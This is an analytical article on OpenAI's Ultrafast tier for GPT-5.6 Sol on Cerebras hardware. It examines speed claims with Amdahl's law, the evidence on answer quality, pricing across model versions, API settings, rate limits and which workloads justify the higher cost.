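Sol's completion time depends heavily on its reasoning setting. Dubach (2026), in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, used Artificial Analysis's data to estimate that Sol takes about 88 hours to complete the full Intelligence Index test set at high, 150 at xhigh and 270 at max. If Anthropic's xhigh is closer to Sol's high or max than to Sol's xhigh, the 7.0 figure could change considerably.

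Fable 5 probably didn't answer every question itself. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request as risky, they can pass it to Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened on 9% of the exam's tasks, which would be about 225 of the 2,500 questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. Cerebras doesn't say how it treated these questions.

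Much of the 7.0 may come from Sol itself. OpenAI reported that Sol without Ultrafast took 61% less time than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, which makes it 2.6 times faster. If the same were true of the exam, Sol on Standard would have needed about 31 hours, and Ultrafast would have made it another 2.7 times faster. This is a rough guess, since the index contains many other kinds of task and the reasoning settings may not match, but it suggests that a customer moving from Standard to Ultrafast could see a much smaller speedup than the exam result.

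The time per question also suggests that Sol spent much of the exam waiting or writing below full speed. Fable 5 took 113 seconds per question, and at 73 tokens per second it could write at most about 8,200 tokens in that time. If Sol wrote no more than that, it needed at most 11 of its 16 seconds at Ultrafast's maximum of 750 tokens per second.

### Comparing Ultrafast with Standard

On 31 July, Cerebras ran GDP-Val, the set of professional tasks, on both Standard and Ultrafast. Both runs used Sol in Codex at medium reasoning, so the comparison measures the effect of the tier itself. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster. At that rate, a task that took an hour on Standard would take just under 11 minutes.

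This is the most useful speed test either company has published, but Cerebras didn't give the number of tasks or the spread of results. It's therefore unclear whether most tasks ran about 5.6 times as fast or a few long ones raised the overall figure. Cerebras later described the tasks as a "quality-matched sample", which could mean that it chose tasks on which both tiers did equally well. That would make the speed comparison fair but leave out any task that one tier did badly.

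In the same post, Cerebras wrote that Ultrafast "completed successful work 6.9× faster" on "matched questions" from Humanity's Last Exam, but didn't say what it was faster than. The sentence before that one in the post compares Ultrafast with the standard endpoint, so most readers will assume this one does too.

The comparison was more likely with Fable 5. Cerebras has described only one exam run, the one in July, and its announcement called Ultrafast "nearly 7×" faster there, even though the two total times give slightly more than 7. A result of 6.9 on a subset of the questions would explain that wording. Cerebras may have kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, which would also explain the phrases "matched questions" and "successful work". If the 6.9 does come from that comparison with Fable 5, GDP-Val is the only published test that isolates the effect of the Ultrafast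 tier.

### Why a 14-fold gain shrinks to 5.6

The gap between 14 and 5.6 is expected when only part of a job becomes faster. It can be calculated with Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that the slow parts of a job limit the benefit of speeding up the rest.

Suppose a task takes a total time *T* on Standard. A fraction *f* of that time goes on generating tokens, and the remaining 1 − *f* goes on everything else. If Ultrafast generates tokens *s* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, then:

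new time = (1 − f) × T + f × T ÷ s

Dividing the old time by the new time gives the end-to-end speedup, *S*:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Cerebras published *S* and OpenAI published *s*, so the unknown is *f*. Rearranging gives:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ S) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ s)

For GDP-Val, *S* is 5.6 and *s* is up to 14, so *f* is 0.821 ÷ 0.929, or about 88%. The 6.9 on exam questions gives about 92%, if Cerebras measured it against Standard. Both figures are plausible, because Cerebras says that generation dominates the work on exam questions, and professional tasks involve more reading and tool use.

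An hour-long GDP-Val task on Standard would then consist of about 53 minutes of generation and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts the 53 minutes to just under 4 but leaves the 7 unchanged, for a total of 10.7 minutes. Almost two-thirds of the time on Ultrafast is therefore spent on work that a faster chip doesn't speed up.

This also limits the gains from even faster chips. If generation took no time, the speedup would be 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which is 8.7 for the GDP-Val tasks and 12.6 for the exam questions. Doubling Ultrafast's speed to 1,500 tokens per second would shorten the 10.7 minutes to 8.8. Halving the time spent on tools, prompts and waiting instead would shorten it to 7.3.

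These results assume that Ultrafast generates tokens 14 times as fast as Standard, which is a maximum. If Ultrafast averaged less than 750 tokens per second during the test, or Standard averaged more than 54, generation must have taken up a larger share of the original time to produce the same overall speedup.

| Actual gain in output speed | Generation's share, GDP-Val (5.6×) | Ceiling | Generation's share, exam (6.9×) | Ceiling |
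|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14× | 88% | 8.7× | 92% | 12.6× |
| 10× | 91% | 11.5× | 95% | 20× |
| 8× | 94% | 16× | 98% | 44× |

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumed gain, so 8.7 is best treated as a rough lower estimate. Generation's share of the original time is much more certain. A 5.6-fold speedup would require that share to be at least 82%, even if Ultrafast had made generation instantaneous.

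The formula also assumes that the model writes the same number of tokens on both tiers. A reasoning model can use more or fewer tokens each time it does the same task, so a single task may speed up much more or less than the average. The time for everything else may also differ, for instance if one tier has a longer queue or processes prompts more slowly. Differences in length should average out over many tasks, but the delay from a slower queue would remain.

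In October, Artificial Analysis found that Sol at its max reasoning setting took 96.5 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, with 91.6 of those seconds passing before the first token of the answer appeared. The model spends most of that wait writing reasoning tokens, which Ultrafast speeds up just as it does the answer, so the wait is not a fixed delay.

By late November the delay at max had fallen to 46 seconds, compared with 19 at xhigh, 4.8 at medium and 1.9 with reasoning turned off. Without reasoning, the delay must be mostly prompt processing and network time. If that part takes about the same time at every setting, it makes up around 40% of the delay at medium but only 4% at max. The more a model reasons, the closer its speedup gets to the gain in output speed. This may partly explain why the exam questions, which ran at xhigh, appear to spend a larger share of their time on generation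 than the GDP-Val tasks, which ran at medium.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a time per task, which was 502 seconds for Sol at max in September. This is the 29,000 tokens that Sol wrote per task divided by 58 tokens per second, so it leaves out the wait for the first token and other overhead. At 750 tokens per second, the same tokens would take 39 seconds, but the full task, which includes this overhead, would speed up by a smaller factor.

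Like the 14x figure, the 5.6x end-to-end speedup is out of date. In November, Sol ran at 112 tokens per second on Standard at medium reasoning, about twice the speed implied in August. At that rate, the hour-long GDP-Val task would take about 32 minutes on Standard. If Ultrafast still needed 10.7 minutes, it would be only three times faster end to end.

### Are the answers as good?

Cerebras says that Ultrafast uses the same weights and precision as Standard, so the answers should be equally good, though not identical. Different chips add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which can occasionally change a token and everything after it. Sol can also give different answers to the same prompt on the same chip. A test of quality therefore has to compare scores over many tasks.

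A fair comparison would give both tiers the same tasks, instructions, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts. A model graded on the best of three tries will score higher than one that gets a single try. Time limits can also affect scores. If an agent has ten minutes per task, the faster tier can finish work that the slower one has to abandon, so it will score higher even though the model is no better.

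The number of tasks determines how small a loss the test could detect. For a model that gets about half of the questions right, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between two runs of 2,500 questions, and about 10 points between two runs of 200. (These are 95% ranges that treat the runs as independent. Comparing the tiers question by question would narrow them.)

Cerebras's GDP-Val test met several of these conditions. Cerebras reported no loss of quality, but the accompanying text didn't give scores, the number of attempts or the grading method. If the "quality-matched sample" contained only tasks on which the two tiers had done equally well, the test isn't evidence that their quality is equal.

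The exam run can't show whether Ultrafast is less accurate than Standard, because it compared Sol with a different model. In Artificial Analysis's exam scores, both at max reasoning, Fable 5 got 53% in June and Sol on Standard got 49% in September. "Comparable accuracy" fits those scores, but it would also fit if Ultrafast had lost a point or two. The same would apply to professional work, where Artificial Analysis's *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found the two models scored similarly. Cerebras could make the exam run much more informative by publishing Ultrafast's score next to a Standard score at xhigh.

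Commenters on Hacker News noticed the missing scores at launch. One complained that "no quality compromise" leaves room for interpretation, and wanted a statement that Ultrafast performs the same as Standard on every test, within the normal variation between runs. The commenter said the closest thing to that was an animated chart of intelligence against speed, with only a mention of internal data. The commenter also said that Kimi K2.6 had behaved differently on Cerebras than elsewhere, especially when calling tools, but gave no measurements. Cerebras's list of what stayed the same, published two weeks later, addressed part of the complaint but included no scores.

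None of this indicates that Ultrafast gives worse answers, but the case for equal quality rests mainly on the companies' description of the model and hardly at all on published results.

### Measurements by customers and outside testers

Artificial Analysis, the obvious firm to check the 750 tokens per second figure, doesn't appear to have published a measurement of Ultrafast. In late November, its *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered the model as sold by OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but had no separate entry for Ultrafast or Cerebras. Limited access to the preview may be the reason.

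Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, VentureBeat reported in May. This is the closest independent figure, and it makes 750 tokens per second for Sol believable. It doesn't confirm that speed, because the two models may differ greatly in size.

Customers have so far offered impressions of Ultrafast's speed. In OpenAI's announcement, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street called the speed increase "impressive" and said it let developers work in a more focused way, but he gave no times. OpenAI also showed Ultrafast and Standard building a 3D warehouse simulator side by side from the same prompt. The demonstration was a single task that OpenAI picked, and it involved a lot of writing, which is where Ultrafast gains most.

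Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Cerebras's launch post that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. At the GDP-Val speedup, two minutes would become about 21 seconds, which fits his account. OpenAI also says that its researchers, who often launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, can now go through several rounds in a working day. It doesn't say how much of the overnight run was spent on the experiments themselves, which Ultrafast would not speed up.

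## Access, request settings and price

OpenAI has published Standard and Fast prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no Ultrafast price. Customers outside the August preview could first buy Ultrafast on 29 September, when OpenAI offered it for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at six times the Standard rate.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on | Output speed | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 54 tokens per second in August, 104–122 in late November | $5 / $30 from 9 July; $4 / $20 from 21 August to 30 November | API customers, from 9 July |
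| Fast | Up to 2.5 times Standard, from 30 July | $10 / $60 from 30 July; $8 / $40 after the August cut | API customers, from 30 July |
| Ultrafast | Up to 750 tokens per second, announced 13 August | None published | Selected customers, from 13 August |

### What GPT-5.6 Sol costs on Standard and Fast

OpenAI charges one rate for the tokens in the prompt (input) and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes (output). On 21 August, eight days after the Ultrafast preview, it cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third. *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the old and new prices.

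OpenAI called the lower price promotional and promised it at least until 21 November. By 6 November it had moved the end date to 30 November, according to that day's version of its price list, *Flagship models*. The 21 November version kept that date and gave no price for December. If OpenAI let the promotion lapse, Sol presumably went back to $5 and $30, so anyone still using the model may want to check the current rate before budgeting.

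When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input rate and multiplies the output rate by 1.5 for the whole request. At the promotional price on Standard, a request with a 3,000-token answer costs $1.14 if the prompt is 270,000 tokens and $2.33 if it is 280,000 tokens.

Prompt caching lowers the bill when requests begin with the same text, as an agent's steps usually do. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input rate to store a processed form of that text and a tenth of the input rate to reuse it.

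Fast costs twice as much as Standard for both input and output. OpenAI renamed it from Priority processing on 30 July but kept the old setting working, so existing software didn't need changes. Since 5 August, Fast has accepted GPT-5.6 prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which cost $16 for input and $60 for output at the promotional rate.

Enterprise customers also get a speed guarantee on Fast, but it is much weaker than "up to 2.5 times". OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets the target for GPT-5.6 Sol at more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. OpenAI checks this using the median request in each five-minute period, so nearly half the requests could be slower without breaking the guarantee. In August, 80 tokens per second was about one and a half times Standard's speed, but by late November Standard was running faster than that.

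### How access to Ultrafast widened

OpenAI asked companies signing up for the August preview to describe their workload, expected usage, current provider and problems with delays. It published no price, and the customers it chose may have paid individually agreed rates or nothing. OpenAI later charged six times the Standard price for GPT-6 Astra. At that multiple, Sol would have cost $24 and $120 after the August price cut.

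OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026) records the first wider release of Ultrafast on 29 September, to API customers using GPT-6 Astra, subject to rate limits. On 8 October, OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Sol for all API users. Both entries describe Ultrafast as reducing the time between output tokens, but neither gives a speed. The figures of 750 tokens per second and 14 times the Standard speed are for GPT-5.6 Sol and may not apply to the newer models, which may run on different chips.

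ChatGPT subscribers can also use Ultrafast without the API. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced a $500 Pro plan and cut back the existing $200 plan (Bonifacic, *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, 2026). An October version of OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* listed Ultrafast as available to eligible plans and workspaces in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a product that carries out longer projects for the user.

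The $200 subscribers first got Ultrafast on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They could use it with GPT-6.2 Sol, while $500 subscribers could use it with either model (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

Subscriptions and API accounts have separate usage rules, so a Pro plan doesn't include unlimited Ultrafast requests from a company's own software. Since 28 October, eligible Pro and Business subscribers have been able to claim up to $500 a month in API credits. If those credits cover Ultrafast, $500 would buy about 1.7 million output tokens on GPT-6 Astra, excluding input charges.

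Ultrafast on GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly never left the preview. The changelog through 5 November has entries opening Ultrafast to customers outside the preview on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not on GPT-5.6 Sol. The price list of 21 November gives Ultrafast rates for four models, and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't among them. The early December version of OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* also omits it, but that is weaker evidence because the FAQ omits the GPT-6.2 models too. Preview customers may still have private access to GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, but everyone else has to choose a newer model.

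### Ultrafast prices for the newer models

All four models on the November list cost twice as much on Fast as on Standard. For Ultrafast, OpenAI charges six times the Standard rate on the two older models. The GPT-6.2 models have an introductory rate of three times Standard through 28 February 2027, which doubles on 1 March. These are the prices per million tokens on 21 November, with input before output:

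| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast | Ultrafast from 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 | $60 / $300 | No change announced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $12 / $60 | No change announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | $24 / $120 | $48 / $240 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 | $6 / $30 | $12 / $60 |

Until March, GPT-6.2 Sol on Ultrafast costs a dollar more per million input tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol cost on Standard in July, and the same for output. It is also half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast, so a customer whose software still requests GPT-6.1 Sol would pay double.

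The higher rate applies to input as well as output, so customers pay three or six times as much for prompts, even though OpenAI describes the benefit of Ultrafast as generating output faster. The higher input price matters most for agents, which send a long and growing prompt at every step.

An agent that runs for 20 steps on GPT-6.2 Sol, with a 100,000-token prompt and 3,000 tokens of output at each step, costs $4.60 on Standard and $13.80 on Ultrafast without caching. If 95,000 tokens of every prompt come from the cache and the agent writes the other 5,000 to it, the task costs $1.04 on Standard and $3.12 on Ultrafast. From March, the cached task will cost $6.24 on Ultrafast, still less than half the current uncached cost.

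OpenAI's cheaper caching option stores text for 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input rate. Since 20 October, customers have also been able to store it for 12 hours at 2.5 times the input rate. The longer option is of little use to an agent that works without long breaks, particularly on Ultrafast, where it costs $150 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra.

In October, long prompts also cost more on Ultrafast. That month's price list, again titled *Flagship models*, shows long-prompt prices of $120 for input and $450 for output on GPT-6 Astra, and $24 for input and $90 for output on GPT-6.1 Sol. These prices apply the same surcharges as on Standard to the Ultrafast rate.

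### How to send a request

Software chooses Ultrafast by setting `service_tier` to `ultrafast` in a request to the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for models that use tools. The body of a request looks like this:

```json
{
  "service_tier": "ultrafast",
  "model": "gpt-6.1-sol",
  "input": "Explain the likely cause of this error: ..."
}
```

The response has its own `service_tier` field, which gives the tier that served the request. Fast also works through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, but OpenAI's instructions for Ultrafast cover only the Responses API. A company that still uses Chat Completions would have to move those requests to the Responses API before using Ultrafast.

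A request can also carry an HTTP header, `OpenAI-Service-Tier: ultrafast`. In October, when OpenAI still called Ultrafast an alpha, it required this header and rejected any other value with an error. By December the header had become optional, but if a request includes it, its value must match the tier in the request body. Code written for the alpha can therefore break if a developer changes `service_tier` to `fast` without updating or removing the header.

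For agents that call tools, OpenAI suggests WebSocket mode, which saves a little time at every step by keeping one connection open. Since 16 October, developers have also been able to use Ultrafast by setting `agent.service_tier` in the Agents API, where OpenAI manages the agent's session.

The tier named in a request overrides the project's default. On 21 October, OpenAI began letting administrators choose which tiers each project may use and restrict tiers for all projects through an organization-wide setting. For example, a company could allow Ultrafast for its live support service and block it for overnight jobs.

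Such limits are useful because a faster model can run up charges more quickly. If GPT-6 Astra wrote continuously at 750 tokens per second on Ultrafast, its output alone would cost $810 an hour, compared with about $10 an hour at 54 tokens per second on Standard. OpenAI has offered hard monthly spending caps for projects and organizations since 22 July. Once tracked spending reaches the cap, the affected requests fail with an error, so a cap set too low can take a live product offline.

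### Rate limits and regions

OpenAI limits how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. In August, there were five usage tiers, and the limits for GPT-5.6 Sol on Standard ranged from 500 requests and 500,000 tokens for the smallest customers to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens for the largest. On 6 October, OpenAI replaced the five tiers with three, called Build, Launch and Grow. Customers now move up automatically as they buy more credits. They can look up the limits for each model in their accounts.

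For each model, Standard and Fast share a limit. OpenAI limits Ultrafast separately, and its changelog doesn't list the number for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers should check their account's limits before moving an agent to Ultrafast, because the agent will send prompts much more often.

Xie and colleagues found that the median prompt for coding agents was 96,000 tokens. With a prompt of that length and a 3,000-token answer, one agent on Standard in August would have used about 106,000 tokens per minute. At 750 tokens per second, it would use about 1.5 million per minute, three times the August limit for the smallest customers. Waiting for tools and processing prompts would lower that figure, but several agents running together could easily reach it.

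Some companies must keep their data in a particular region, usually for legal reasons. Ultrafast can process GPT-6.1 Sol requests globally, in the United States or in the European Union. It can process GPT-6 Astra requests only globally or in the US, so companies that must keep their data in the EU can't use that model on Ultrafast. Regional processing adds 10% to the price, which brings GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast to $13.20 for input and $66 for output.

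### When a request doesn't get the speed the customer asked for

OpenAI may downgrade some Fast requests to Standard when Fast is performing poorly and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. It charges the Standard rate for those requests.

As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, growing from one million to ten million would take six increases, or about an hour and a half. All of a customer's projects count toward the same limit, so a large batch job in one department could slow down a chatbot in another. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping such jobs off Fast.

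A downgraded request returns `service_tier` set to `default`, meaning Standard. But `default` alone doesn't prove a downgrade, since the software may have requested Standard. The project's current setting can't confirm a downgrade either, because an administrator may have changed it since the request. It's safest to record both the tier requested and the tier returned. On GPT-5.6 and earlier models, a successful Fast request returns `priority`, the old name, so a careless check could wrongly report a failure.

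OpenAI has not said that Ultrafast requests fall back to Standard as Fast requests do. In its FAQ, it limits its guidance on Fast's pricing, rate limits and policies to requests marked `fast`, and calls Ultrafast a separate tier. An Ultrafast request therefore may not move to Standard automatically, and if it does, it may not be billed at the Standard rate.

The request might fail instead. Since 2 September, the API has returned error 429 with the code `slow_down` when traffic rises too quickly, and error 503 with the code `server_is_overloaded` when a model is temporarily overloaded. Either response may include how long to wait before retrying. In a live conversation, even a short wait could cancel the benefit of Ultrafast, so the software should be able to resend the request on Fast or Standard.

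A response marked `ultrafast` also doesn't guarantee a particular speed. Customers can estimate the speed by dividing the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, by the request's total time. The estimate will be somewhat below the true output speed because the total includes the wait before the model starts writing. If it is far below what the customer expected on long answers, the tier is probably running slowly, though the customer still pays the Ultrafast rate.

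## Deciding which work to run on Ultrafast

Ultrafast is worth paying for when the model's writing takes up most of a task's time and somebody is waiting for the result. To check this, a team can measure where the time goes, estimate how much time Ultrafast would save, calculate the cost of each hour saved, and identify who would use that hour. The calculations below use GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI published speeds for it. A customer buying Ultrafast for a newer model would need to substitute that model's prices and measured speeds.

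### Measuring where the time goes

Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, divide an agent's time into three parts: OpenAI's servers check and process each request, the model generates tokens, and the customer's computer runs tools and prepares the next prompt. A faster chip mainly shortens token generation.

The work on OpenAI's servers, once too small to notice, became a bottleneck when OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras chips and output speed rose from about 65 tokens per second to nearly 1,000. The servers reprocessed the whole conversation at every step, even when little of it had changed. WebSocket mode keeps the conversation in memory while the connection lasts, so several of the checks cover only the new text. With this and other fixes, agent tasks ran 40% faster end to end. A team whose agent still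 sends each step as a separate request should probably try WebSocket mode before paying for a faster tier.

To estimate how much time Ultrafast could save, a team needs to record each call's wait for the first token, number of output tokens and total time, and to time the tools separately. *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?*, a post by Appwrite, which sells server software to app developers, recommends the same measurements and gives the example of an app where generation takes 40% of the time in slow requests. By Amdahl's law, making generation 14 times faster would make those requests only about 1.6 times faster.

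A team can also underestimate the gain if it treats the whole wait for Sol's first visible word as fixed, since much of that wait can be reasoning. It also makes sense to measure during the hours when the work normally runs, because Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists system load among the main influences on latency.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 calls to Sol, reads 200,000 input tokens, writes 60,000 output tokens and spends 3 minutes running tools. Its time on each tier is roughly:

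task time = tool time + (output tokens ÷ output speed)

With the speeds from OpenAI's August launch and the promotional price of $4 and $20 per million tokens, that gives:

| Tier | Writing | Tools | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.7 min | 3 min | 21.7 min | $2 |
| Fast | 7.5 min | 3 min | 10.5 min | $4 |
| Ultrafast | 1.3 min | 3 min | 4.3 min | $12 |

The $12 assumes that Sol on Ultrafast would cost six times the Standard rate, as GPT-6 Astra does.

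Moving from Standard to Fast costs $2 and saves 11.2 minutes, or about $11 per hour saved. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs another $8 and saves 6.1 minutes, or about $78 per hour. Going straight from Standard to Ultrafast averages $35 per hour, but the last six minutes are much more expensive than that. For anyone who can use Fast, it is therefore the better baseline for judging Ultrafast.

The example leaves out prompt processing and other delays between calls. If each of the 40 calls waited 1.9 seconds, as calls to Sol did on Standard in November with reasoning turned off, the run would take 1.3 minutes longer on every tier. Ultrafast would then be 4.1 times faster than Standard instead of 5.0.

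It also leaves out caching, and 5,000 input tokens per call is low for a coding agent. If each call also reused 91,000 cached tokens, bringing the total close to the median prompt length that Xie and colleagues found, the task would cost about $3.70 on Standard and $22 on Ultrafast. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast would then cost about $143 per hour saved.

The choice depends just as much on Standard's speed. By late November, Sol was writing about 112 tokens per second on Standard at medium reasoning, so the task would take 11.9 minutes at that speed. Paying $10 more for Ultrafast would save only 7.6 minutes, which works out to about $79 per hour saved.

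Tool time has a different effect:

| Tool time | Standard | Ultrafast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 min | 1.3 min | 14× |
| 3 min | 21.7 min | 4.3 min | 5.0× |
| 15 min | 33.7 min | 16.3 min | 2.1× |
| 1 hour | 78.7 min | 61.3 min | 1.3× |
| 3 hours | 198.7 min | 181.3 min | 1.1× |

Ultrafast saves 17.3 minutes in every row for the same $10, but that is a smaller share of a longer task. Few people will care whether a three-hour job ends 17 minutes sooner. There is no gain when something else sets the finishing time, such as a long test that runs while the model is writing or a software release scheduled for a fixed hour.

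Each hour saved can cost much less on newer models. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the same tokens cost $1 on Standard, $2 on Fast and $3 on Ultrafast at OpenAI's introductory rate. If the three tiers ran at the speeds in the example, moving from Fast to Ultrafast would cost about $10 per hour saved, rising to $39 when the Ultrafast price doubles in March 2027.

### Who is waiting for the result

Many companies pay more than $78 for an hour of an engineer's time, but Ultrafast saves that time only if the engineer would otherwise have sat idle. An engineer who starts an agent and turns to other work loses little when the agent takes six minutes longer.

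Switching to other work during a wait has its own drawbacks, which Cerebras cites in its case for Ultrafast. It argues that fast replies let people go deep on one problem instead of switching between several agents, and that routine tasks that run in parallel can stay on Standard. Cerebras has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sensible, and it applies best to tasks that become short enough to wait for. Most people will wait 21 seconds for what used to be a two-minute job, but if an hour-long job drops to 11 minutes, they will probably still do something else.

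### OpenAI's suggested uses

In August, OpenAI suggested five kinds of work for Ultrafast, each with an outside deadline. Whether the speed matters depends on what else has to happen between the model's answer and that deadline.

**Incident response.** When a critical system fails, the model reads logs, recent code changes and engineers' reports, then suggests a cause and helps prepare a fix. Even a modest outage costs a business more than $78 an hour, so price is rarely an obstacle. Speed helps if finding the cause takes up much of the outage. If engineers find it in 5 minutes and need 40 more to rebuild and restart the system, a faster model changes little. Reading logs also usually involves long prompts and short answers, which limits the benefit because the wafers' advantage is in generating text. Cerebras includes cyberattacks in this category. In those cases, defenders also need permission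 to act on the answer quickly, for instance by disconnecting a server.

**Financial research and security.** Here the model assesses transactions or market signals while conditions are changing. Ultrafast helps when it can meet a deadline that the other tiers would miss. If a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for five minutes, the example agent would finish in time on Ultrafast but not on Fast. A shop's card terminal needs an answer within a second or two, which is probably too short for Sol to investigate anything on any tier. An analyst who needs a report by tomorrow morning doesn't need the extra speed.

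**Customer support and voice.** Appwrite estimates that people in a spoken conversation tolerate about a second of silence. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens per second, so even Standard writes a reply far faster than anyone could say it. The delay comes from what the model writes before it starts to speak. If it needs 500 tokens of reasoning, the caller waits 9 seconds on Standard and 0.7 on Ultrafast. Ultrafast therefore leaves about a third of a second to recognize the caller's speech, process the prompt and look up an account. In a text chat, the customer can tolerate a longer pause and start reading while the model is still writing.

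**Commerce.** Answering shoppers' questions faster pays off only if some of them are leaving because of the wait. An answer with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 2 cents on Standard and 13 cents at six times the price. A shop that makes $10 on each order would need about one extra sale per 90 answers to cover the difference. It can test this by sending half its visitors to each tier and comparing sales.

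**Live experiments.** Ultrafast can let a researcher fit several rounds of an experiment into one session if the model's writing, not the experiment itself, is the slow part of each round. The researcher also has to be free to look at each result when it arrives.

### What early users describe

OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast when an alert reports a fault. The model reads logs and traces (records of how a request moved through the system), summarizes colleagues' conversations, suggests what to check next, and helps prepare or test a fix. The evidence keeps changing during an incident, so a slow answer may already be out of date when it arrives.

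OpenAI's researchers use Ultrafast to search internal sources, query data and summarize what they find across connected tools. This work requires constant tool calls, so the speedup depends on how quickly the searches and databases respond.

Developers at Jane Street seem to use Ultrafast mainly to work alongside the model. John Crepezzi said the speed "enables different ways of using the models". This fits the argument about attention better than it fits any of the deadlines on OpenAI's list. Appwrite also names Podium, Basis and Rogo as preview customers. The public accounts are all favourable, but they come from the companies selling the service.

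Reactions were much harsher when OpenAI began selling Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol in October. 智东西's *GPT-6.1 Sol极速版快8倍，但依然口碑秒崩？* (2026), a Chinese news report, found almost nothing but complaints and mockery under OpenAI's announcement. Some users said the model managed only 20 to 30 tokens per second on Standard. Ultrafast would then reach 160 to 240 tokens per second at the report's maximum speedup of eight times. Replies to a launch post are a poor sample of customers, but they show why a large speedup can be a weak selling point if Standard is slow.

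智东西 also pointed out that GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast costs slightly more than GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, on Standard. The example task would cost $6 on Sol and $5 on Astra. If Sol often gets a task wrong, Astra is probably the better buy, because failed attempts have to be rerun or fixed by hand. Ultrafast makes more sense for work that Sol already does well.

### Cheaper ways to save time

OpenAI's *Cost optimization* guide for developers recommends making fewer requests, using fewer tokens and choosing smaller models, all of which usually lower both the bill and the waiting time. Ultrafast lowers only the waiting time, so it makes sense to try these changes first.

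For time-sensitive applications, Anthropic recommends a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, would do the example task for 22 cents on Fast, compared with $4 for Sol. The difference in speed is smaller. At the minimum speeds OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers, Luna would take 13 minutes and Sol 15.5, if both wrote the same number of tokens.

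The choice depends on whether the smaller model is good enough. Rogo, which sells AI software for finance, tested all three GPT-5.6 models on financial work. Sol gave the most correct final answers, but Rogo judged Terra the best balance of quality, speed and cost. It recommended Luna, which wrote the fewest tokens, for large volumes of work on a tight budget. A company can test the models the same way on a few dozen of its own tasks.

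Lowering the reasoning level can also save time. Dubach estimates that Sol takes about three times as long at max as at high. If the example agent wrote its 60,000 tokens at max and needed only 20,000 at high, the high run would take 9.2 minutes on Standard and cost $1.20. That is faster than the max run on Fast, at less than a third of the price, but it only helps if the answers are still good enough.

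Cutting the visible output can help too. *Optimizing LLM prompts for low latency*, a post from the outage-software company incident.io, describes a prompt that had the model explain its reasoning. Dropping the explanation cut the output from 315 tokens to 170 and the wait from 11 seconds to 7.

**Parallel requests on Standard.** If the example task splits into four equal, independent parts, four agents on Standard would finish in about 5.4 minutes, a minute later than one agent on Ultrafast. Even if each agent had to read all 200,000 input tokens, the total cost would be $4.40 instead of $12. Few tasks divide this evenly, and somebody has to combine the parts. But GPT-5.6's ultra setting also runs agents in parallel, and OpenAI reported gains from it on tests of web research, security and command-line work.

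Parallel requests are an even better choice for many separate tasks. If the account's rate limits allowed it, a hundred copies of the example task started together on Standard would all finish in 21.7 minutes. Running them on Ultrafast instead would cost an extra $1,000 and save 17 minutes.

Steps that depend on one another are harder to speed up this way, so long chains of them are the best use of Ultrafast. A developer can sometimes start the next step on a guess, as OpenAI's latency guide suggests, and cancel it if the guess is wrong. For example, a support system could start writing a reply while another request checks whether the message breaks the rules.

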